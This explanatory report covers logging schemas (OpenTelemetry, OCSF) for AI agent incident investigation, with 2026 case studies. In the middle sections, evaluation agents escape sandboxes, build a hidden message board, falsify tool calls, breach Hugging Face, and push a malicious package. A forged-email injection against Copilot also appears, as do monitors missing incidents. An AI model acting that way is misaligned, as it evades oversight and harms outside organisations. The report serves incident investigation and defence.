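# Standardized activity records for AI agents as a basis for incident reporting

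## What is an agent activity record, and how does it differ from an incident report?

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool and receives the result, until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, search files and spend money. An agent activity record is a machine-readable account of such a run, containing the instructions the agent received, the actions it took and the results, with times and identities attached. An incident report is a statement that an organisation makes to a regulator, a stock exchange or the public about an event that caused or could have caused harm. Software produces activity records continuously, and most cover runs in which nothing goes wrong, whereas people write incident reports rarely and choose what to include.

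Some engineers and policy researchers want companies to keep activity records in a common format, as security teams increasingly do with their logs. Investigators could then compare incidents across companies, and regulators might get reports they can use. Interest grew in 2026 after agents escaped from security tests and reached other companies' real systems, including the servers described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The industry still has no standard way to report such failures, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The lessons tend to stay inside individual companies, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

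### One run, step by step

A clerk in a small firm's accounts office might ask an agent to pay a furniture supplier's March invoice. The agent's model produces only text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. It relies on a second piece of software, the harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. A tool call is one request by the model to act outside itself. The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, then the harness runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model.

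| Step | What happens | What a record of the step would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The clerk asks the agent to settle the invoice | Time, the clerk's identity, the agent's version, the model's name, the firm's standing instructions, the clerk's words |
| Email | The model calls the email tool and gets the supplier's message | Tool name, search terms, the message with its sender and the bank account it gives |
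| Database | The model calls the database tool to look up the order | The query, the login it ran under, the order for €1,840 and the supplier's bank account on file |
| Payment | The model calls the payment tool | Amount, receiving account, the permission that covers the payment, the bank's reply |
| Answer | The model writes to the clerk that it has paid the invoice | Time and text of the message |

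Actual log entries are almost as simple as this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example for an agent that sends an email. The entry contains an identifier for matching it with other systems' logs, the agent's version, the user, the tool, the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the attachment, the permission that covers the email, and the time to the second.

Suppose the supplier's email is forged and gives a thief's account number, and the agent sends the payment there. The record shows that the receiving account matches the email but not the database, so an investigator can quickly see where the wrong number came from. Without the record, the firm would know only that €1,840 went to the wrong account.

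Most of the vocabulary for such records predates AI agents. Telemetry is data that a running system emits about its own operation. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open, vendor-neutral telemetry standard, divides it into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message that often lacks the context an investigator needs, such as where a call came from. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as an error rate. A trace is the record of one whole task, made up of spans, each covering one timed step. The clerk's request would open the top span of the invoice trace, and the calls to the email, database and payment tools would be spans beneath it.

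Identifiers link the spans in a trace. In the toy example in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, three spans carry the same trace identifier. Two also carry the identifier of a parent span, and the one without a parent is the start of the task. The spans in a trace can come from different services or data centres, which is partly why people hope to use something similar for incidents that involve more than one company.

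A transcript is the full text of one agent run: the instructions, tool calls, results and any recorded chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Anthropic uses "trace" as another word for transcript, but an OpenTelemetry trace may contain almost none of this text. Under OpenTelemetry's draft *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software records the instructions and messages only if someone opts in, because they are likely to contain personal data. A firm that kept the default settings could have a trace of the invoice run that shows times and the model's name but doesn't include the forged email.

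### Capturing, describing and reporting

Discussions of agent records often conflate three jobs that different people do at different times. One is capture, which means recording an event when it happens. Capture has to come early because the text an agent was working from may vanish when the run ends, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, points out.

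Describing events in a common way requires a schema, which is an agreed set of event types and fields with fixed names and meanings. Without one, two firms could each capture every payment their agents make, but their records would be hard to compare if one writes the amount in cents under "value" and the other writes it in euros under "total". OpenTelemetry's draft conventions and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open schema for security events, are attempts at such agreement. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the logging articles of the EU's AI Act require events to be captured but prescribe no specific fields for tool calls or for an agent's changes to its stored memory.

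Incident reporting starts only when someone decides that an event qualifies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines it as a formal, generally one-way notification to a designated authority, triggered by a specific event. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes reporting from information sharing, in which companies continually exchange findings, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. Its definition is narrower than ordinary usage, which also covers statements to investors and the public.

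An incident report normally contains less than the activity record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that the report include the exact version of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and the relevant log entries with sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers would keep the complete inputs and outputs and give them to investigators on request. In the invoice example, the regulator might learn that a forged email had misled a payment agent, while the firm kept the clerk's messages and the supplier's bank details.

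But a report also needs facts that no harness can capture. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed template in which the reporter states the nature and severity of the harm and the people and organisations affected. The invoice trace ends with the agent's message to the clerk, so the firm has to find out some other way whether the bank recovered the money or the supplier stopped deliveries. Records can also lack facts about the agent's own dealings. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a web-browsing agent's log of screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

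Incident reports often come without a public activity record. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues write that public advisories described the flaw but left out the information needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. To work that out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and its reasoning text. An incident can also have a full record but no report, because nobody noticed it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

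In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme for reporting agent incidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia, a chipmaker in the coalition, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system and that the harness is the "flight recorder". This popular industry comparison slightly blurs the difference between an activity record and an incident report. NASA's system collects voluntary, confidential reports from people, whereas a flight recorder runs whether or not anyone reports anything. The SAFE draft asks members both to preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities and permissions and, separately, to send a first confidential report within four business days.

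There is also disagreement about which events should be reported, especially near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If the bank's fraud filter blocks the payment to the thief, the firm has had a near miss. The agent's record differs from the record of the theft only in the bank's reply and perhaps in what the agent does next, but the firm's duty to report may be completely different. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident by harm that has occurred and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near-harm events, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The Frontier Model Forum would leave many near misses to voluntary sharing, because a very broad duty to report could make the serious reports hard to pick out. SAFE would have its members report some near misses.

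Limiting incident reports to realised harm could exclude many events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events that became public from 2022 through 2026. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI itself acted, and only 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. These figures can't be used to estimate how often near misses happen, because the catalogue includes research demonstrations and flaws that researchers disclosed responsibly. Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% reflects what they collected, not the risk of using agents.

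### Who holds the pieces

In practice, the invoice firm would hold only part of the record, not all of it as the example has assumed so far. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that runs the model for some purpose, and it has the harness logs, the permissions it granted and the clerk's request. The developer, which may be a different company, built the model and knows what changed between versions. It may also have the chain of thought if the model runs on its servers. The email host and the bank are tool providers with their own logs, and a cloud provider may run the underlying machines. The affected organisation, here the unpaid supplier, has a gap in its accounts and may never have heard of the agent.

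Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm. Hugging Face's investigation illustrates this. According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company reconstructed the intruding agent's actions from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, then matched them with logs from its own platform.

Current guidance divides the work the same way. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers build logging that can capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and deployers configure it for their own use and protect the logs from tampering. When several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating software must keep the logs coherent across organisations. That last duty looks the hardest to assign when the affected organisation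 never agreed to deal with an agent.

### What has to hold

The case for resting incident reports on a common activity record is a chain of six claims, and each can fail.

1. Someone recorded the events. The operator may have left message text switched off, or the agent may have started a program whose later actions never passed through the harness. No field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down, as Zhao puts it.

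2. The fields mean the same thing at every company. Say two firms each log a payment as "approved". At one, the clerk clicked a button in the agent's chat window. At the other, a separate server issued a permission for that amount and that recipient. Zhao works through the same distinction with an email, and it decides whether the agent broke the firm's policy.

3. Investigators can join the records. The firm's payment entry and the bank's need a shared identifier, or times and amounts that agree closely enough to match. Pustozerova and colleagues expect trouble from inconsistent clocks and from systems that hold conflicting data.

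4. The records are true. A flight-booking agent may end its run with the message that it has booked the flight, but what counts, in Anthropic's example, is whether the reservation exists in the database. Deliberate falsification is possible too: Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent under an attacker's control may manipulate its logs.

5. The records reveal the cause. The invoice records lead back to the forged email. Whether the model missed the mismatch between the two account numbers, or registered it and went ahead anyway, is harder to establish. The chain of thought may help, though Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

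6. The records reach someone able to act on them. A mechanism for receiving reports is not the same as the capacity to respond, the Frontier Model Forum notes, and a regulator with excellent traces and no staff to read them is not much better off than before.

A common schema directly provides only a shared meaning for each field. It can make records easier to join if it includes a shared identifier, and it gives engineers a list of things to capture, but it doesn't ensure that entries are accurate or that someone is available to analyze them. The records can still be worth having even if not all the claims hold perfectly. For example, once the firm has traced the account number to the email, it can make its payment tool reject any account that differs from the one on file, even if nobody learns why the model used the wrong one.

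## What did investigators of the 2026 agent incidents need from the records?

Two investigations in the summer of 2026 tested much of this chain in practice. The first concerned agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill, which got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. After OpenAI disclosed the case, Anthropic searched its own archive and found that its Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. In both cases the agents were doing security exercises without the safeguards that the companies put on their public products. The investigators had far more data than anyone could read but still lacked some of what they needed.

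### One intrusion, two investigations

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and it credits a language model that it runs over its security telemetry to separate real signals from noise. Its logs covered only its own machines, but the agents were directing the attack from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that they had taken over. The sandbox belonged to a customer of a cloud company. Hugging Face managed to copy some of the agents' logs from it while forcing the intruder out of its own systems.

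Schneier quotes a summary of the timeline that Hugging Face reconstructed from these logs and its own. According to that summary, the timeline covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. The agents had encrypted some of their code, and an AI model deciphered most of it. Elastic, a security software company, dates the timeline to 27 July, two weeks after the last action.

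Hugging Face also had trouble finding a model to analyze the logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it still did not know which model the intruder was using.

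OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. It had given its agents access to an internal package store, a server from which they could install software, and the agents had begun using the server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when staff noticed some of this activity. Much of it came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities.

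| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximately) | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, which is a systematic probe for open network connections | Traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
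| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package store, which had failed under heavy agent activity | Took the store offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
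| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls from the package store's accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their cases |

The staff who investigated on 27 June had already worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or the significance of its messages. OpenAI later used the underlying logs to date the first confirmed file that an agent wrote to the store to 07:59 UTC on 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led to the discovery.

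OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. Before the incident, it had used such monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents and much less on research runs.

The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, an attack that OpenAI treats as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, OpenAI staff preserved files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside software host. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

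Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package store, and the same storage account. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives a similar sequence, in which OpenAI recognised the connection when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Ordinary security logs contain identifiers of this kind, so the companies didn't need the agents' transcripts to recognise that they were investigating one intrusion. But someone had to make contact, and OpenAI did so for a different reason.

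The two published timelines still do not match exactly. Hugging Face's count begins at 02:28 on 9 July, while OpenAI says the agents first ran code on the borrowed sandbox at 08:30 that day. The difference may come from what each company counted as an action.

### What the outside researchers had to work with

OpenAI also brought in outside researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the six days they spent at the company's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They focused on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how OpenAI had handled the incident.

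One of the researchers' two main sources was OpenAI's 20 July copy of the message board. The agents wrote messages by creating folders whose names contained the text, and shared files by splitting them across hundreds or thousands of such names. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names starting with "zz", which the agents used to mark messages, and the researchers pieced these together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

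The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, which OpenAI assembled in two stages. For the first two visits, it searched for known traces of the intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of the eventual total. The researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, so for the third visit OpenAI searched for the message board's location instead and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

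They could tell individual agents apart in these transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Hugging Face's summary, written from the target's side, refers to "the agent" in the singular.

Each transcript gave approximate start and end times for the run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them instead, then checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. So OpenAI's systems held at least some exact times, and the difficulty was attaching them to very large transcripts after the event.

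Wijk and colleagues looked in their transcripts for the action that had written each of 100 random messages, and estimate that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some gaps seem to come from resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran, and some transcripts appear to end too early. A small share of communication went through other channels, including outside services, which the copy of the board did not cover. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases the researchers found were small experiments.

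At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and the researchers did not establish why. They suspect that an external process killed the agents, but they did not check the ends of those transcripts to confirm it. It is therefore unclear whether the records lacked the reason or nobody had time to look for it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and time was short, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI's safety filters obstructed the work until the company gave the researchers a version without them. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers were slow to catch. One left a large amount of data out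 of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident, but they say a similar investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

### Anthropic searches its archive

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic began searching transcripts of its own security evaluations for incidents that nobody had reported. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all such evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of these runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

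Anthropic told Claude in the prompts for these evaluations that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Hugging Face had been running its own investigation when OpenAI called, but these organisations had nothing for Anthropic to match its transcripts against.

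Other parties had some of the evidence. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone connected it with an AI evaluation before Anthropic read the transcript.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so the archive had held evidence of it for about three months. Once Anthropic started looking, it found that evidence in a day. The company lists real-time monitoring of evaluation logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and says that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

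But the quick search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to search, and that they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, the oldest of the four, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

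Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to security and the logs of sub-agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is a useful check on the method, although Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The scan also depended on Claude's judgement. In a separate test, Anthropic found that new monitors that read chains of thought would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. The wide scan caught that incident, but it might have missed a less conspicuous case with similar reasoning.

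A developer's search may also miss runs by other organisations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this as a separate incident, which became known through the institute's report.

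METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that the two can extend. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on METR's new access to internal systems. That month METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which is based solely on a report Anthropic had written. For now, the public account of the incidents is mostly Anthropic's own. By September the company had revised its July interpretation of why the models acted as they did, and it has examined the January incident only preliminarily.

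### What a common schema would have changed

A common schema would have removed few of these obstacles by itself.

| Obstacle | Main trouble | Would a common schema have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own logs did not cover the sandbox | Someone else's machine held the logs | No |
| OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the June alert | Slow escalation | No |
| Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login to the package store | Missing capture of identity | No, unless it required a separate identity for each run |
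| The two companies connected their cases four days after the public notice | No routine exchange of identifiers | Partly |
| Commercial models refused to analyse the logs | Safety filters | Hardly |
| Transcripts lacked times for individual actions | Times stored apart from the text | Yes, if it made times compulsory |
| Parts of some transcripts were missing | Missing capture | No, though numbered entries would expose the gaps |
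| Both companies at first overlooked relevant transcripts | Poor inventory | Partly |
| Investigators had too much to read | Volume | Partly |

The missing times are the clearest case for a schema. If the records had included a start and end time for every tool call, as spans do, Wijk and colleagues would not have had to estimate them. But a consistent format within OpenAI would have been enough, even if no other company used it.

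The companies might have connected their cases on 16 July if Hugging Face had published the hostname and the storage account in machine-readable form that day and OpenAI had automatically searched its own logs for them. This assumes Hugging Face had already singled out those two details. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended by then, but OpenAI's agents were still running, and on 19 July they gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An earlier match could have led OpenAI to stop them before that happened. The schema would have made the search easier, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the data and OpenAI would have had to act on a match.

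An inventory, which is separate from a record format, lists which records exist, who produced them and in what environment. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments that Irregular had built. If the index had contained the missed transcripts and every run had included a field naming the environment's builder, Anthropic could have used one query in July to retrieve all the runs in Irregular's environments, and would probably have found the January incident then.

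A field for network access could have misled investigators. Both Anthropic and Irregular believed that the environments had no internet connection, so they would presumably have entered "none", and a search for runs with internet access would have missed the runs that mattered. To be useful here, the field has to be based on observed network traffic, because the actual configuration may differ from the intended one.

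The message board would have caused a similar difficulty. A log in a standard format would probably have listed the agents' messages as the creation of folders in a package store, because technically that is what they were. OpenAI could search for the board only once it knew where the board was. The identity field would not have helped much either, since OpenAI had given many runs the same login, so they would all have had the same value in that field.

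Structured records would have made the volume somewhat more manageable. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but only seven runs were part of an incident. A network address can appear in a transcript for many harmless reasons. If the records had separately listed the addresses the agent contacted, the first pass might have flagged far fewer transcripts. A person or model would still have had to judge whether each contact was authorised.

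A schema can do little about the safety filters. With structured fields, Hugging Face could have sorted the events by time, machine and account without sending any attack code to a commercial model. To learn what the code did, it would still have needed a model whose filters would not block it. OpenAI removed the filters for Wijk and colleagues, but Hugging Face had no such arrangement when it needed one. It now advises other companies to have a suitable model ready on their own servers before an incident.

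OpenAI's own remedies are mainly about capturing activity and escalating concerns. It is setting up a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments, and it wants its system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the teams it pages can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also specifying which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part and who can decide to stop a run. The monitoring baseline is the closest to a common schema, but it applies only within OpenAI. Under the pausing rule, the staff who traced the June port sweep to a message board would have struggled to justify letting the run continue.

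These cases therefore support consistent records within each company more than they support an industry-wide format. A public statement by OpenAI prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic acted on it within two days without any shared data.

Outside investigators have more to gain from a common format because they have to learn each company's records from scratch. Wijk and colleagues spent part of their second visit to OpenAI learning how the company had assembled the datasets from the first visit. METR is now examining Anthropic's transcripts, so it will have seen serious agent incidents at two companies. To compare how long each company's agents continued after the first sign of a problem, it will need times for individual actions from both companies and a definition of "action" that fits both sets of records.

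## Which common schemas for agent actions exist, and what do they record?

Two open schemas already have fields for the actions of AI agents. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI come from software engineering, where teams use traces to find out why a system is slow, failing or expensive. OCSF comes from security, where teams want logs from many products in one format. A company that adopts either can keep a consistent record of which tools its agents called and when. But neither has a dedicated field for a person's approval of a payment, and by default an OpenTelemetry record wouldn't contain the amount paid.

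Two other proposals are less settled. The OWASP Agent Observability Standard extends OCSF. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines a separate format for agent audit trails.

### OpenTelemetry's spans for agents

OpenTelemetry formed a group on generative AI in April 2024, at first only to standardise records of calls to language models, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The group later added agents and tools. Each kind of step has a named span, with attributes that are fields with fixed names, such as `gen_ai.tool.name`. Four spans matter most for agents.

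| Span | What it covers | Attributes always required | Opt-in attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | Operation name, provider | Standing instructions |
| `invoke_agent` | Giving an agent a task | Operation name, provider | Standing instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
| `invoke_workflow` | Running a process that coordinates several agents or other AI operations | Operation name | Messages in and out |
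| `execute_tool` | Running one tool | Operation name | Arguments and result |

Each call to the model gets its own span, usually named `chat`. In the invoice trace, the top span would be `invoke_agent`, the three tool calls would be `execute_tool` spans, and the model calls would add several `chat` spans.

There are two more levels between "required" and "opt-in". Software must include a conditionally required attribute when some condition holds, often just that the information is available, and should normally include a recommended one. The spring 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only one attribute on every `execute_tool` span, the operation name, which is `execute_tool`. It recommends including the tool's name and the call's identifier. Greptime reports that version 1.41 began requiring the tool's name in the span's title. Before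 then, a firm that recorded only the minimum could have shown that its agent ran a tool and for how long, because every span has a start and an end, but not which tool.

The `invoke_agent` span also records the agent's name, identifier and version, and an identifier for the conversation, all of which are conditionally required. The conventions record the requested model separately from the model that responded, since a provider may answer a request for a general model name with a specific dated version. The provider's name is less reliable because several services offer other companies' models through OpenAI's interface. OpenTelemetry says software should record the most likely provider and warns that this may be wrong.

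`execute_tool` is a reasonable definition of an "action" for METR's work across two companies, but actions defined this way can vary in size. An agent that runs fifty commands in one script makes one tool call, while an agent that runs them one at a time makes fifty.

Workflows have a similar problem. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, software should report an `invoke_workflow` span only if it can reliably tell a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents, treats a "crew" as a separate concept, so crews should appear as workflows. In ADK, Google's agent framework, the coordinator is itself an agent, so it should appear as `invoke_agent`. Both frameworks would be following the convention, but an investigator who counted workflows at two firms could count different things.

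### Why the text is missing by default

Messages, tool arguments and tool results are all opt-in, partly for privacy. OpenTelemetry also notes that the text is often large, so storing it can be expensive, and that user data and operational data may need different access rules. For example, an engineer checking response times doesn't need to read the supplier's emails.

Developers can leave the text out, which is the default, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers putting the text on the spans best where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met, such as in testing before release. It recommends storing the text elsewhere for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data.

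That third arrangement looks the most useful for incident work because the firm could give an investigator the trace straight away and release the forged email later, under tighter control. However, the spring 2026 text still has a "TODO" where it should describe a common way to write the reference, so two firms could both follow the advice and produce references that no shared tool can open.

Firms that turn capture on may still have gaps in their records, because the software can let users filter or shorten messages. Many telemetry systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A firm that kept one trace in a hundred would probably not have the trace of the payment to the thief unless it exempted payments from sampling. OpenTelemetry says that any code for uploading text to outside storage should run whether or not the system keeps the span, so the email might be saved even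 if the trace is not.

### An unfinished standard, unevenly applied

The conventions still have "Development" status, which means that names and structures may change. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository so that they could develop separately from the rest of the project. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August, and none appears to have followed by early December. In June, the repository's front page had a "TODO" in place of the schema's address, which software uses to identify the version a record follows.

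Several versions of OpenTelemetry's schema are in use at once. OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing recording software to keep their default output, which follows version 1.36 or earlier, and to offer the newest version as an option. Version 1.37 reorganised how software records chat history and renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Two firms running the same recording software could therefore produce different field names if one had changed a setting.

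Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, ranked 13 tools that produce or convert this kind of telemetry, and found that many departed from the conventions:

- Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard field names with their own.
- Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including numbers.
- OpenLIT listed tool calls as attributes of the parent span and did not give them spans of their own, which would leave the payment without a start and end time.

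Groves works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and calls the ranking personal. Groves found that Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework follow the specification closely, but also warns that a mismatched field name can produce a zero on a dashboard with no error message. For an investigator, this is worse than an obvious failure, because a search that misses every payment gives the same result as a search of a week with no payments.

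### OCSF's events and the AI profile

OCSF sorts security events into categories, such as Application Activity, and divides each category into event classes with their own fields. The API Activity class, number 6003, covers requests that one program makes to another. Each request has an activity number for create, read, update or delete. OCSF combines the class and activity numbers, so a "create" request has the type 600301. An analyst can search for that number across logs from many vendors.

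A profile is a bundle of extra fields that can be attached to several classes. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile called `ai_operation`. According to lmodel's *Class*, a third-party rendering of the schema, the profile contains a recommended object, `ai_model`, which describes the model, and an optional object, `message_context`, which covers the protocol, roles, clients and session in an exchange with an AI system.

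The profile applies to three existing classes (API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity) and does not add one for agent actions. The invoice agent's payment would be an API event, its database lookup could be a datastore event, and any program it started would be a process event, each with some added detail about the model. This suits security teams, who can use the same search for actions by a person, an ordinary program or an agent. The disadvantage is that these events have no equivalent of the `invoke_agent` span, which groups all the steps of one task.

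OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security flaws, has tried to fit agents more closely into OCSF with its Agent Observability Standard (AOS). *AOS tracing with OCSF* gives three example records, all in the API Activity class. In the first, a customer service agent queries a database. The time, the agent's name and the database service go into ordinary OCSF fields. The query, the model, the agent's version and a one-line reason for the action go under `unmapped`, which holds data that has no field in the schema.

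The examples are marked as version 1.0.0 of the schema, so they don't use the newer `ai_operation` profile, which at least has a place to record the model. The first and second examples both record a database query, but the query text is under `tool_call.arguments` in one and under `step.operation.tool.inputs` in the other. Both have activity number 1, which stands for "create" in this class, although the query only reads data. The query has a question mark where the customer's number should be, so an analyst couldn't tell whose data the agent had looked up.

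These are only illustrations, and a careful implementer could fix them. Still, if one set of documentation describes the same action in two ways, separate companies working from it will probably differ even more in how they record it. OWASP's documentation for the mapping has no release date, and it is unclear how finished AOS was in December 2026.

### The invoice payment in both formats

Suppose the agent has used a tool called `send_payment` to send €1,840 to the thief's account. The OCSF column below uses the API Activity class with the `ai_operation` profile, and follows OWASP's examples where OCSF allows more than one option.

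| Fact | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | `gen_ai.operation.name`: `execute_tool` | `type_uid`: 600301 (API Activity, create) |
| When it happened | Start and end of the span | `time`, or start and end under `trace.span` |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name`: `send_payment` | `api.operation`: `send_payment` |
| Identifier of the call | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `metadata.correlation_uid` |
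| Amount and receiving account | Inside `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (opt-in) | No fields of their own; inside `unmapped` |
| Bank's reply | Inside `gen_ai.tool.call.result` (opt-in) | `status` and `api.response` |
| Bank's server | No attribute on this span | `dst_endpoint` |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.agent.id`, on the `invoke_agent` span | `actor.user`, with the type "AI Agent" |
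| Clerk | No generative AI attribute | `actor.user`, if the agent is not already there |
| Model | `gen_ai.response.model`, on the `chat` span | `ai_model` |
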